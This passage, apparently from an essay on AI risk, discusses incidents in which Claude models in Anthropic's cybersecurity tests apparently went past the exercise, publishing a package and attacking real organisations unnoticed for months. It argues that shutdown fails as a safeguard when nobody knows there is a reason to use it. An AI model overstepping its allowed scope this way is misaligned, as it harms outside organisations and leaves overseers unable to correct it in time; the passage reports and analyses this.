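People who thought of the model as a clever person would not have predicted these events either. Piper suggests that, for most tasks on a computer, people will predict Claude best by asking what a very smart and motivated human would do. But Anthropic thought a human tester would probably have realised, from the lengths needed to publish the package, that this was no longer just an exercise.

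The incidents are also relevant to the statement in Field's survey that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. None of the models in Anthropic's four cases prevented anyone from stopping it, and the company halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day in July when it saw signs of trouble. By then the attacks were long over. The earliest took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was ample time to turn the model off, but nobody knew there was a reason to.
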